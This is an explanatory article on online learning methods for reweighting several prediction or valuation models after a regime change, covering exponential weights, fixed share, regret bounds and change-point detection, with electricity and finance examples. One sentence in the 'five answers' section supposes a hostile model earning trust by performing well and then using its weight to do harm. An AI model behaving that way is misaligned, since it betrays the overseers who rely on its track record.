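# How an AI system should reweight its own models after a regime change

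## The problem of several models and a changed environment

Many AI systems use several models to predict the same quantity or value the same outcome. The system combines the models' outputs using weights, which sum to 1 and set how much each model influences the result. Models with fewer past errors usually get more weight, which is sensible as long as the conditions that produced those track records persist. A *regime change* is a lasting change in how the environment produces outcomes, after which a different model may be the best one. The round at which it happens is the *change point*. From then on, the old weights are unreliable, but weights based only on the last few results can be unreliable too, because those results may be luck.

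Most of the mathematics comes from online learning, the study of predictions made one after another with feedback in between. The textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) traces the field to work by David Blackwell, James Hannan and others in the 1950s. Researchers in the field call the models "experts".

### Electricity and recommendations

The French electricity company EDF forecasts national demand to plan production, mainly with a statistical model that uses the calendar, the temperature and recent consumption. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) reports that a model of this type had an average error of 1.39% from September 2019 until the lockdown in March 2020, and 4.83% in the first month of lockdown.

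They then combined twelve forecasts, using an algorithm that sets weights by past performance. One was a crude forecast made by running the ordinary model as if every day were a Saturday. Its error over the autumn and winter would have been 8.33%. But with businesses shut, weekdays had come to resemble Saturdays, and the algorithm immediately gave this forecast a large weight. Its own error was still high, at 6.09%, but its predictions were too low while the others were too high, so adding it cut the combined error from 3.01% to 2.54%.

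The Saturday model's bad record did not count against it, however, because the researchers added it to the pool only when lockdown began, with a fresh weight of one twelfth. They knew the date, but a system running on its own would not be told it. Wang, Goude and Yao (2026), in *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation*, tested this harder case on French demand, using seven models trained on data up to 2018. Weighting the seven by their record gave a typical error of 690 megawatts before lockdown and 2,453 during it. No choice of weights could have removed all of that error, because a weighted average lies between the lowest and highest forecasts, so if all seven are too high, the average is too. When Wang and colleagues added sixteen forecasts that correct the original seven using their recent errors, the lockdown error fell to 1,086.

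Models that assign values to outcomes raise the same problem. *ReAlign* (2026) describes a kind of recommender system that separately estimates whether a user will click on, watch, like or share an item, then calculates the item's value as a weighted sum of these estimates. The weights reflect what the product's owners care about. If users begin to click on items that they abandon after two seconds, clicks should get less weight, even if the click estimates remain accurate.

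### Loss, regret and feedback

Time runs in rounds, numbered 1 to T, and the system holds N models. In each round it commits to its weights, then the outcome arrives. A *loss* is a number, here between 0 and 1, that scores how wrong a model or the system was in that round. The system's *regret* is its total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight:

regret = (system's total loss over T rounds) − (smallest total loss of any one model)

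Regret measures how well the system predicts relative to its models, not in absolute terms. If every model predicts badly, a system with low regret does too.

What the system can learn about its models depends on the feedback it gets. Under *full feedback* it learns the loss of every model after each round. For example, once the day's electricity consumption is known, it can score all twelve forecasts, including those that had almost no weight. Under *partial feedback* it learns only the loss of the model or action it used. *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) uses partial feedback to train a language model with several reward models, which score answers as a stand-in for human judgement. For each batch of questions, the system picked one reward model, trained the language model on its rankings, and recorded how well the training went, but learned nothing about how the other reward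 models would have done. On three reasoning datasets this beat averaging all the reward models' scores by 2.67 percentage points of accuracy, and running one model at a time took less computation. However, the system judged success by the training loss, which measures how clearly the language model learned the rankings, not whether the rankings were right. Electricity forecasts can be checked against a true figure the next day, but judgements about values often never can.

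### Kinds and causes of change

*Drift* is any change in the data over time. *When to Retrain* (2026) distinguishes abrupt drift, such as a fraud pattern that changes overnight, from gradual drift, such as users' preferences shifting over weeks, and recurring drift, such as the alternation of weekdays and weekends. The remedy depends on the pattern. An abrupt change gives the system a natural point at which to discard the old record, which gradual drift lacks. When drift recurs, a system that discards its weekday weights on Saturday will need them again on Monday.

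Not all drift calls for new weights. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) describes a treatment that doctors offer mostly to the severely ill, who are also less likely to recover. If the share of severe cases changes, the statistical link between treatment and recovery changes too, even though the treatment works as before. A system that has no record of severity cannot distinguish this from a change in the treatment itself. Changes that look alike in the data can still need different responses. When the share of severe cases changes, a system that forecasts recoveries should reweight its models, but one that decides whether the treatment helps a patient of a given severity should not.

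It also matters who or what produced the change. The simplest cause is nature, with weather as the standard example, which is indifferent to the system. A human opponent may instead have planned the sequence of outcomes in advance. Mathematically, this is the same as weather because the sequence is fixed before the first round, but a planner can pick the worst sequence, while weather produces it only by accident. An *adaptive opponent* chooses each outcome after seeing what the system has done so far. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi mention games and the stock market as examples.

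Finally, the system may cause the change itself. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this problem, gives the example of a navigation service that tells drivers the fastest road out of a concert. So many drivers take it that it is no longer the fastest. Similarly, when a bank charges higher interest to customers with a high predicted risk of default, it makes them more likely to default. In such cases reweighting may not solve the problem, because each new set of weights changes the environment again.

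### Exponential weights

The basic rule for setting weights by record is *exponential weights*, also called multiplicative weights. Every model starts with weight 1/N. After each round the system multiplies each model's weight by e to the power of minus η times its loss, and rescales so that the weights again sum to 1:

new weight of model i = (old weight of i) × e^(−η × loss of i) ÷ (sum of the same product over all models)

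The learning rate η is a positive number that sets how strongly each round's loss affects the weights. Over repeated rounds, the exponents add up, so each model's weight is proportional to e^(−η × its total loss so far). A mistake in round 1 therefore counts as much as an equally large mistake in the latest round.

The rule comes with a strong guarantee. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that its regret is at most

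(ln N)/η + ηT/8

for every possible sequence of outcomes, with no assumption about where the outcomes come from. (The proof needs losses between 0 and 1, and a loss function for which an averaged prediction never does worse than the average of the separate losses.) The best choice of η brings the bound down to the square root of (T/2) × ln N. Regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows, and since N enters only through its logarithm, adding models costs little.

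Exponential weights is closely related to Bayesian updating, the standard method of revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Suppose each model assigns a probability to every possible outcome, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. With η = 1, the factor e^(−loss) equals that probability, so the update multiplies each weight by the probability the model gave to the outcome. This is Bayes' rule, with each weight treated as the probability that its model is the true one. *Competing with Gaussian linear experts* (2009) describes the two methods as virtually identical, though their interpretations differ because exponential weights does not require any of the models to be true. The Bayesian reading makes the weakness easy to see, because the only hypotheses are "A is right throughout" and "B is right throughout", and the update cannot give any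 weight to "A is right until March and B afterwards".

### One hundred rounds each way

Suppose a system weights two models, A and B, with η = 0.5. For the first 100 rounds, A is right (loss 0) and B is wrong (loss 1). Then the environment changes, and for the next 100 rounds B is right and A is wrong. The system's loss in each round is the weight it puts on the wrong model.

At the change point, A's weight is e^50 (about 5 × 10^21) times B's. Each later round divides this ratio by only e^0.5 (about 1.65).

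| Rounds since the change | Total loss of A | Total loss of B | Weight of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | almost exactly 1 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | more than 0.999999 |
| 90 | 90 | 100 | 0.993 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |

After A has been wrong 90 times in a row, the system still gives it over 99% of the weight. B needs 100 rounds to match A's weight, because its 100 old mistakes still count in full. If A had been right for 1,000 rounds first, B would need 1,000. Raising η does not help, because the weights are equal when the total losses are equal, whatever η is. A larger η only makes the eventual shift from A to B more sudden. *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (Hu, 2026) attributes the problem to the multiplication, since a weight that has become tiny can recover only gradually.

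By the usual measure, regret against the best single model, the system has done very well. It loses about 1.6 in the first 100 rounds and 98.9 in the second 100, for a total of 100.5. Each model alone loses 100, so the regret is only 0.5, even though the system was almost entirely wrong for half the run. The guarantee held, but the best single model was the wrong comparison. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (Lu and Zhang, 2019) describes ordinary regret as meaningful only where one model performs well over the whole period. It instead uses *tracking regret*, which compares the system with the best sequence of models that has a limited number of switches. Using A for 100 rounds and then B would have lost nothing, so the tracking regret with one switch allowed is 100.5.

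A model with a very poor record may never catch up. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give an example with three models and three regimes of equal length. The third model, C, loses 5 points in every round of the first two regimes, then beats its nearest rival, B, by 1 point per round in the last. With 10,000 rounds in all, C enters the last regime 30,000 points behind B and makes up only about 3,300 points in the 3,300 or so rounds that remain.

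### The opposite failure

The system could instead drop the weights and use whichever model has the best record so far, a rule called *follow the leader*. This is no quicker in the example above, since A has the better record up to round 200. It can also do much worse than either model alone, as a small variant of another example from Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi shows. In round 1, A loses 0.5 and B loses nothing, so B leads by 0.5. In round 2, B loses 1 and A loses nothing, so A leads by 0.5. In round 3, A loses 1 and B loses nothing, and the losses keep alternating, so the leader always loses 1 in the next round. Over 200 rounds, follow the leader loses at least 199, while either model alone loses about 100.

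An opponent can do this without watching the system. Follow the leader involves no chance, so an opponent who knows the rule can work out its choices and write down the whole sequence beforehand. The same is true of any rule that picks one of two answers outright, without randomness. Exponential weights with η = 0.5 loses about 112 over the same 200 rounds, because it gives a model with a half-point lead a weight of only 0.56. Its regret is about 12.6, within the guaranteed limit of 13.9.

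Shortening the memory does not solve this problem. A system that uses whichever model did best in the last round would make only one mistake after the change from A to B, but it would be wrong every time on the alternating sequence. A system with a long memory is slow to adapt after a real change, while one with a short memory reacts to noise or can be exploited by an opponent, and the system cannot determine in advance which kind of sequence it faces. The French data show the same problem without an opponent. Wang and colleagues calculated in hindsight the best memory length for their correction method in each period: about 1,000 days before lockdown, 44 during it, and more than 3,000 afterwards.

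### Five answers and what divides them

Researchers have proposed broadly five ways out:

- Follow recent success, but keep a minimum share of weight on every model so that any of them can come back quickly (the rule called fixed share is the classic version).
- Run a statistical test on the incoming data, and when it raises an alarm, discard the old record and learn afresh.
- Store the models or weights that worked in earlier regimes, and bring them back when similar conditions return.
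- Keep the weights nearly equal at all times, on the ground that past records are too poor a guide to justify anything else.
- Act only where trusted models agree, and otherwise ask a *mentor*, a trusted person or policy that the system can consult at a cost.

Which of these rules is best depends partly on whether the system can score all its models. If it learns only about the model it used, an idle model may become the best one without any sign of this in the data. The choice also depends on whether someone engineered the change, since an opponent can easily manipulate the weights of a system that moves them quickly on recent evidence. A hostile model in the pool poses a separate danger, because it can gain weight by performing well for 100 rounds and then use that weight to do harm in the next. Equal weights would give it influence even without a record of good performance. Whether agents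 built on language models change course after a regime change roughly as these rules prescribe is an empirical question.

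## Following recent success while keeping every model in play

After a regime change, the new results may be few and noisy, but they are the only direct evidence of which model works now. A system can follow them without knowing what changed or why. The algorithm that picked out the Saturday forecast during the French lockdown used only forecast errors and had no information about closed shops and offices.

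Exponential weights also relies on results, but it lets a model's weight fall too low to recover quickly. The obvious remedy is to set a minimum weight.

### The fixed-share rule

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, proposed a rule that does this, called fixed share. After each round it updates the weights in two steps:

1. It applies exponential weights, multiplying each model's weight by e^(−η × its loss) and rescaling. Call the result for model i v_i.
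2. It takes a fraction α of all the weight and divides it equally among the N models:

new weight of model i = α/N + (1 − α) × v_i

The switching rate α is a number between 0 and 1. Every model ends the round with a weight of at least α/N, however bad its record. In Herbster and Warmuth's original version, each model shares only with the others, so the divisor is N − 1, but this makes little difference. The system stores one number per model and does a fixed amount of work on each. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2013) describes the rule as lying between two extremes. With α = 0 it is exponential weights, and with α = 1 it resets all weights to equal after every round, so the system never learns which model is better.

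Take the earlier example again, in which A was right for 100 rounds and then B for the next 100, with η = 0.5, and add the sharing step with α = 0.01. During the first 100 rounds B's weight falls only to 0.013, because every round returns 0.005 to it. After the change it grows quickly:

| Rounds since the change | Weight of B under fixed share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 0.046 |
| 4 | 0.126 |
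| 6 | 0.287 |
| 8 | 0.523 |
| 12 | 0.882 |
| 20 | 0.985 |

B overtakes A after eight rounds instead of 100. Under exponential weights, B would still have less than 10^−17 of the weight after twenty rounds. The length of the old regime also no longer matters much. If A had been right for 1,000 rounds first, B would still overtake it after eight.

Over all 200 rounds, fixed share loses about 12.3, compared with 100.5 for exponential weights. Its loss is slightly higher while nothing is changing (2.9 in the first 100 rounds instead of 1.6) because some weight always stays on the wrong model. It also handles the alternating sequence on which follow the leader does badly, losing about 112 in 200 rounds, the same as exponential weights.

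### Bayesian updating over sequences

The sharing step in fixed share follows from Bayes' rule when the hypotheses are all possible sequences of models, with one model per round. Exponential weights uses single models as its hypotheses.

Koolen and de Rooij assign each sequence a prior probability by treating it as the result of random draws. The first draw picks each of the N models with probability 1/N. Before every later round, the sequence keeps its current model with probability 1 − α and draws again from all N with probability α. In the example, "A for 100 rounds, then B for 100" gets a prior probability of about 0.0009, while exponential weights gives it zero.

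Two models and 200 rounds allow 2^200 sequences, far too many to update one at a time. But to set the weight of model i, the system needs only the total probability of all the sequences that use i in the coming round, and it can calculate this from the previous round's totals:

- When an outcome arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies model i's total by the probability that i gave to that outcome. This is the exponential update, with logarithmic loss and η = 1.
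- A sequence can then use model i in the next round for one of two reasons. It was already using i and kept it, which has probability 1 − α, or it picked again and landed on i, which has probability α/N whatever it was using before. Adding these up over all sequences gives (1 − α) × v_i + α/N, which is the sharing step.

Fixed share therefore gives exactly the same weights as full Bayesian averaging over all the sequences. For other losses, the same algebra works with e^(−η × loss) in place of a probability. Koolen and de Rooij treat the prior as a device for building the algorithm, not as a belief about how the world changes. The guarantees hold even if the real changes look nothing like random draws.

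### What each switch costs

The matching performance measure is tracking regret, which here compares the system with the best sequence of models that switches at most m − 1 times and so has at most m stretches.

For logarithmic loss, the Bayesian view gives a bound in one step. The probability that the system assigns to all the outcomes together is a sum over sequences, in which each term is a sequence's prior times the probability it gave to the outcomes. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them. Taking minus the logarithm, the system's total loss exceeds that of any chosen sequence by at most minus the logarithm of the sequence's prior. For Herbster and Warmuth's version of the rule, that comes to

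ln N + (m − 1) ln(N − 1) − (m − 1) ln α − (T − m) ln(1 − α)

The first term is the extra loss from not knowing which model is best at the start, and the second is the extra loss from not knowing which model takes over at each switch. The other two are the extra loss from not knowing when the switches happen.

Suppose there are 10 models and 1,000 rounds divided into 5 stretches, so 4 switches, with α = 4/999 to match the actual frequency of switching. The terms are then 2.3, 8.8, 22.1 and 4.0, or about 37 nats in total. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, as a bit is for logarithms to base 2.) Over 1,000 rounds, the probability the system gives the actual outcomes is therefore at most 3.6% lower per round, on a geometric average, than that of the best sequence with four switches chosen in hindsight. Little of this loss is avoidable. About 2.7 × 10^15 sequences have exactly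 four switches, and a system given the number of switches in advance, with its prior spread equally over those sequences, would still have a bound of 35.5 nats.

For losses between 0 and 1, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, prove a bound with similar ingredients:

tracking regret ≤ [ln N + (m − 1) ln(N/α) + (T − m) ln(1/(1 − α))]/η + ηT/8

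With the best choice of α and η, this is of order √(mT log(NT/m)). For the same 10 models, 1,000 rounds and 4 switches, it comes to about 137, while the bound on ordinary regret, with no switches allowed, is 34. Regret bounds are thus much larger for bounded losses than for logarithmic loss, where they grow only with the logarithm of T. *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret* (Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues, 2016) shows that this logarithmic kind of bound also holds for a class of losses that includes squared error.

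According to Lu and Zhang, nobody can improve the √(mT log(NT/m)) bound in general, but a much smaller one is possible when the best sequence has small losses or when losses change little from one round to the next. The two-model example meets the first condition because its best sequence has zero loss. In that example, the general bound on fixed share's tracking regret is 28.5, and the actual regret is 12.3.

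### Choosing the switching rate

All this assumed a well-chosen α. The logarithmic-loss bound for 10 models, 1,000 rounds and 4 switches shows what happens otherwise:

| Switching rate α | Bound on tracking regret, in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 66.4 |
| 0.0004 | 42.8 |
| 0.004 | 37.2 |
| 0.04 | 64.6 |
| 0.4 | 523.0 |

If α is too small, a model that becomes the best starts from a lower weight and takes longer to recover, but the delay grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. In the two-model example, B overtakes A after 27 rounds even if α is one in a million. If α is too large, the system keeps giving weight to models that predict poorly. With α = 0.2, the wrong model in that example never has less than 21% of the weight. When changes are rare, guessing too low is therefore safer, because the extra loss comes only at the few switches rather than in nearly every round. But either mistake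 can add up over a long run. Koolen and de Rooij show that the extra loss from a wrong α can grow in proportion to T if the true frequency of switching stays the same.

A simple way to avoid the guess is to let α fall over time, using 1/t in round t. Adamskiy and colleagues show that the logarithmic-loss bound is then

ln N + (m − 1) ln(N − 1) + m ln T

or 45.6 nats in the example. That is 8.5 more than with the ideal α, for a rule that needs no information about the number of switches. Its drawback is that the system becomes slower to adapt the longer it runs, since after a million rounds α is one in a million.

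Another option is to run several copies of fixed share, each with its own α, and weight the copies by their past performance. Under logarithmic loss, ten copies add at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats, to the regret of the best copy. *Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions* (2026) applies this idea to an investment system that in each period can play safe, follow a prediction or do the reverse. It runs fixed share over a grid of switching rates because nobody can know the right rate in advance, and its regret bound is the bound for the best rate on the grid plus a fixed term for using the grid. Averaging over all values of α instead of a grid would give a bound of about 42.5 nats in the example, but Adamskiy and colleagues note that the computation per round then seems to grow with the square root of t.

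### Performing well on every interval

Tracking regret is summed over the whole run, so it can be low even if the system did badly for a stretch. Adaptive regret is stricter because it is the system's largest regret on any unbroken interval of rounds.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Adaptivity*, trace the current form of the measure to Hazan and Seshadhri (2007), who also gave a way to keep it small. Their system starts a new copy of an ordinary learner in every round and weights all the copies by their records. A copy that starts just after a regime change has no record from the old regime, so it soon does better than the older copies and gains weight.

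Adamskiy and colleagues prove that if each copy runs exponential weights, the combined system is fixed share with α = 1/t. A fresh copy gives every model a weight of 1/N, so giving that copy a fraction α of the total weight has the same effect as the sharing step, which takes that fraction and divides it equally among the models. Fixed share is also equivalent to another construction in the same paper, in which the system adds imaginary models that "sleep" until a certain round and then copy a real one.

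They also calculate the exact worst case. Under logarithmic loss with a constant α, the largest possible regret on an interval from round t₁ to round t₂, starting after round 1, is

ln(N − 1) − ln α − (t₂ − t₁) ln(1 − α)

The worst case occurs when the model that is about to become the best fails completely in the round before the interval, which reduces its weight to the minimum. With 10 models and α = 4/999, the worst case for a 100-round interval is 8.1 nats, whether the interval begins in round 50 or round 850. The worst cases for the five stretches add up to the 37 nats of the tracking bound, so fixed share tracks a changing best model well because it does well on every interval.

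Adamskiy and colleagues then prove that for any algorithm, some version of fixed share has an equal or better worst case on this measure for every interval. A designer who gave up on early intervals still could not get a substantially better guarantee for late ones. This is the best formal argument for the rule, but it covers only worst cases under logarithmic loss. Adamskiy and colleagues leave open whether fixed share is also optimal for related losses such as squared error.

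For bounded losses in general, the best possible adaptive regret is of order √T, or about 100 for 10,000 rounds. That bound guarantees nothing on a 100-round interval, where no system can lose more than 100 anyway. Fixed share can do better if η and α are set for one interval length chosen in advance. With 10 models and intervals of up to 100 rounds, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' bound is then about 20.

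*Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz, 2015) removes the need to choose a single time scale. It calls an algorithm *strongly adaptive* if, on intervals of every length τ, its regret is close to the best an algorithm could achieve on those τ rounds alone. The proposed method divides time into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, and starts a fresh copy of a learner on each block. Copies on short blocks adapt fast, while those on long blocks have more data. In each round, the system picks one active copy at random, with a probability that depends on that copy's record so far. Only about log₂ t copies are active in round t, or 20 in the millionth round.

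For N models, regret on an interval of length τ that ends in round s is then of order (√(log N) + log s) × √τ. Zhang and colleagues report that later work reduced this to about √(τ log T) for a broad class of problems. Their own algorithms achieve that rate for several types of loss function, without the type being specified in advance. All these results require full feedback.

The constants in a bound matter, but statements of its order omit them. Daniely and colleagues' explicit bound includes the term 40 × log(s + 1) × √τ. In a run of a million rounds with 10 models, the bound guarantees nothing for intervals shorter than several hundred thousand rounds. The algorithm may do much better in practice, but the proof does not guarantee a quick response to a change that lasts a week.

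### Windows and discounting

A more familiar way to follow recent results is to give old ones less weight, or none. A *sliding window* counts only the losses from the last W rounds. *Discounting* multiplies every past loss by a factor λ, slightly below 1, in each new round, so old losses fade gradually.

Both would have helped in the two-model example. With a window of 20 rounds, B catches up with A 10 rounds after the change, when the window holds equal numbers of results from each regime. With λ = 0.95, which also gives a memory of about 20 rounds, B takes the lead after 14. But the delay is proportional to the memory, so a system with a 200-round window would need the full 100 rounds. Fixed share can keep a long record and still shift weight to a different model quickly when the new evidence is clear.

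Each method has its own measure of regret, and both measures are closely related to adaptive regret. *Online Learning with Limited Information in the Sliding Window Model* (2026) defines sliding-window regret as the system's loss over the last W rounds minus that of the best model over the same rounds, taking the largest value reached during the run. This is regret on intervals of fixed length W. Discounted regret gives recent rounds more weight, and *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning Achieves Uniform Discounted Regret* (2026) shows that, against any one model, it is a weighted average of the regrets on all intervals ending at the current round. A strongly adaptive system therefore has low discounted regret for every discount factor at once, so in theory it doesn't need to choose a memory length.

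Windows and discounting do have a use that fixed share lacks. They can also act inside a model, on the data from which it estimates its parameters. The right memory there depends on how fast the environment moves. Wang and colleagues analyse a linear model with d parameters and a memory of about h rounds, and show that the part of its extra error that depends on h is of order

dT/h + h × (total movement of the best parameters)

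A short memory makes the first term large because the model estimates its parameters from little data, while a long memory makes the second large because the estimates lag behind. Ignoring constants, the two terms balance when h is the square root of dT divided by the total movement, so four times as much movement calls for half the memory. This is consistent with their French results, where the best memory was much shorter during lockdown than before it. Since no one knows the movement in advance, Wang and colleagues run versions with different memories and use the weights to choose between them.

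### Learning the rule from data

Fixed share moves the same fraction of weight every round and divides it equally among the models. Hu trained a Transformer (the type of neural network behind large language models) to try to improve on this. After each round, it takes the models' recent losses as input and sets the learning rate, the fraction of weight to share, and how to divide that weight among the models. The models still make the forecasts. Hu trained the Transformer on past sequences for which a separate program had worked out the best series of switches in hindsight, so it learned to predict when a switch was coming and which model would take over.

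The fixed-share bound shows why this could help. Each switch adds ln N to the bound because the rule shares weight equally, without predicting which model comes next. If the Transformer sends a proportion q of the shared weight to the right model, the switch adds −ln q instead. With 1,024 models, each switch adds 6.9 under equal sharing, but 0.7 if half the shared weight goes to the right model.

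In Hu's simulations, the Transformer improved on fixed share by between 1% and 5% across seven kinds of changing environment. Hu used 32 models, 600 rounds and 20 sequences of each kind. Where the best model switched abruptly, average tracking regret was 25.7 for exponential weights, 19.6 for fixed share and 18.9 for the Transformer. Most of the benefit therefore came from sharing weight among the models, which fixed share already does. The Transformer's advantage over fixed share grew with the number of models, from about 2% with 64 to 6% with 1,024, which is consistent with the theory.

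The results were different in a test on household electricity use. Fixed share barely improved on exponential weights, with an average tracking regret per round of 0.0187 against 0.0194. A hand-designed rule for uneven sharing reached 0.0100, and the Transformer reached 0.0082. In this test, performance depended heavily on how much weight the rule moved and which models received it. But this was one run on one dataset, and Hu presents it as a check on the simulations, not as evidence about deployment.

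The Transformer itself learns from past regime changes, so a new kind of change may mislead it, just as old records mislead exponential weights. Hu limits the damage by always dividing a small part of the shared weight equally, which keeps the added loss from a switch finite however wrong the Transformer is.

In *Cost-Sensitive Online Window Size Selection for Portfolio Management*, Liu and Hsieh (2026) use fixed share to choose a window length. Each of their models builds a stock portfolio from a different number of past days, and the system holds a weighted mixture of these portfolios. Changing the weights requires trades, so they add trading costs to the regret. The best α is then lower than without these costs, because the sharing step causes trades.

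In a simulated market whose returns depended on the previous 63 days for the first half and the previous 5 days for the second, fixed share moved its weight to the right window faster than exponential weights. On real shares it did worse:

| Cumulative return | Dow Jones sample, 2021–2024 | S&P 500 sample, 2020–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights | 21.2% | 567% |
| Fixed share | 17.7% | 461% |
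| Best single window, in hindsight | 98.4% (5 days) | 1,913% (126 days) |

The S&P 500 returns are inflated because Liu and Hsieh removed every company that joined or left the index during the period, which no investor could have done in 2020. This affects all the methods, so the comparison between them is more informative than the returns themselves. The weights stayed nearly equal throughout in both samples, which suggests that no window outperformed the others clearly enough for either rule to favor it. In the Dow Jones sample, six of the eight windows would have earned more on their own than either mixture.

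*Adaptive Bayes exactly tracks information over intrinsic time* (2026) uses a measure called *tracking gain*, the loss per round that the best sequence of models with a few switches would have saved over the best single model. On an artificial example with built-in switches, the gain was 0.284. On four real data streams it was between 0.0005 and 0.0014, and one forecaster was the best in all four quarters of every stream. No method, including fixed share with α = 0.02, beat the best single forecaster on any of these streams. A developer can calculate the tracking gain from past losses before choosing a rule, to judge whether switching is likely to help. If the gain is close to zero, fixed share mainly adds some loss in exchange for protection against future changes, though past data cannot show whether a larger change is coming.

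### What the guarantees leave out

Like ordinary regret, tracking and adaptive regret measure loss relative to the system's own models, so bounds on them don't guarantee a small total loss. If a regime change makes all the models bad, fixed share can only shift weight quickly to the least bad one.

The bounds also guarantee nothing about any single round. In the two-model example, fixed share puts more than 87% of its weight on the wrong model in each of the first five rounds after the change. That hardly matters for electricity forecasts, where tomorrow's accuracy makes up for today's error, but it matters a lot if one of those rounds involves an irreversible action. When the best sequence makes no mistakes, the bound of 137 for bounded losses would allow 137 complete failures in 1,000 rounds, and they could all come at the worst possible moments.

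The cap on losses makes this worse. The bounded-loss proofs require a maximum, so Hu counts any loss above 1 as 1, and a loss of 1,000 counts the same as a loss of 1. Hu points out that the guarantee then applies only to the capped losses.

The minimum weight that lets a good model return also keeps a model in play if it is always dangerous. Some systems average their models' outputs, but others choose one model at random in each round, with probabilities equal to the weights. With 10 models and α = 4/999, a system that chooses at random has at least a 0.04% chance per round of acting on its worst model, and about a one in three chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 rounds.

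## Detecting the change and starting afresh

Fixed share moves weight in every round without testing whether the environment has changed. The alternative is to let the record build up as usual while running a detector (a statistical test on the incoming data), and to restart the record only when the detector raises an alarm.

In the earlier two-model example, where A was right for 100 rounds and then B for 100, fixed share lost 12.3. A system that uses exponential weights and resets both weights to one half when a detector raises an alarm could lose less. If the alarm comes two rounds after the change, the system loses about 1.6 before the change, 2 while it waits for the alarm and 1.6 afterwards, or about 5.2 in total. A false alarm would add only about 1.6.

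Restarting matters more when the models learn. Fixed share treats each model as a black box that learns from all the data, including data from regimes that have ended. In *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share*, Koolen and van Erven (2010) constructed a sequence of ten stretches in which the outcomes started from zero each time and rose at one of two speeds, and used two models, one suited to each speed. Fresh copies trained only on their own stretch did much better than models trained on all the data, and the gap was so large that the losses had to be plotted on a logarithmic scale. No reweighting could have closed that gap, because the old data had made both models' predictions worse.

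### CUSUM and the price of caution

The classic detector is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, survey it and its descendants. In its basic form the system must know the probability distribution of the data before the change, f₀, and after it, f₁. For each observation x it calculates the log-likelihood ratio, log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)), which is positive if x is more probable under the new distribution. It adds these up, but never lets the total W fall below zero:

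new W = max(old W + log-likelihood ratio, 0)

The alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold b. Before the change, the ratio is negative on average, so W keeps returning to zero. After the change, W climbs. The floor at zero has the same purpose as the minimum weight in fixed share. Without it, a thousand ordinary rounds would leave W at a large negative number that new evidence would first have to cancel.

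Xie and colleagues illustrate the test on random data with a standard deviation of 1, whose mean moves from 0 to 0.1 in round 500. The shift is invisible in a plot of the data. With b = 2, CUSUM raised the alarm 60 rounds later. With b = 1 it would have been faster, but it would also have raised a false alarm in round 112. That run was lucky. A standard approximation gives these averages for the same shift:

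| Threshold b | Average delay, in rounds | Average time to a false alarm, in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 190 |
| 2 | 250 | 1,040 |
| 5 | 820 | 32,000 |

As the threshold rises, the delay grows roughly in proportion to it, but the time to a false alarm grows exponentially. If the system tolerates one false alarm per 1/δ rounds, the delay is about log(1/δ) divided by the average log-likelihood ratio per round after the change. For a shift of size Δ in data with standard deviation σ, that average is Δ²/(2σ²), so

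delay ≈ 2σ² log(1/δ)/Δ²

With σ = 1 and one false alarm per 1,000 rounds, a shift of 2 takes about 3 rounds to detect, a shift of 0.6 takes 38, and a shift of 0.1 takes about 1,400. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds a third to each of these delays, and halving the shift quadruples them. Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that, when false alarms must be very rare, no test with the same false-alarm rate has a much shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. Others later proved that a slight variant of CUSUM is exactly optimal.

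### When the old and new means are unknown

A system that weighs models seldom knows what its data will look like after a change, and often has only an estimate of what they looked like before. The usual substitute is a two-sample test. The system splits the data since the last restart into an earlier block of a observations and a later block of b, and calculates

D = |average of earlier block − average of later block| ÷ (σ × √(1/a + 1/b))

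D is the difference between the averages before and after a split, divided by the standard deviation that difference would have by chance. Since the system doesn't know where the change happened, it computes D for every possible split and keeps the largest.

Two things make this harder than CUSUM with known distributions. Trying many splits in every round gives noise many chances to produce a large D, so the threshold has to be higher. Also, if the old regime lasted a rounds, the average D² at the true change point approaches but never exceeds aΔ²/σ², however long the new regime lasts, because the old mean remains uncertain. A change that comes soon after a restart may therefore never become detectable. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that no procedure can reliably detect a shift much smaller than σ/√a.

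Fixed share can be used to detect a change without assuming what the new data will look like. *Score-based Change Point Detection via Tracking the Best of Infinitely Many Experts* (Markovich and Puchkin, 2024) runs exponential weights and fixed share side by side and subtracts fixed share's total loss from that of exponential weights. The difference stays small while nothing changes and grows after a change. In the two-model example, it is −1.3 at the change point and rises to about 10 over the next twenty rounds.

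### Probabilities for when the regime began

A detector need not give a plain yes or no. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, calculate a probability for every possible *run length*, the number of rounds since the last change point. For each run length the system keeps a copy of its predictor that has learned only from the rounds in that run. When an observation arrives, it takes four steps:

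1. It multiplies the probability of each run length by the probability that the corresponding copy gave to the observation.
2. It moves a share 1 − h of each result to a run length one round longer, and the remaining share h to a run length of zero, where a fresh copy starts.
3. It rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.
4. It updates each continuing copy with the observation.

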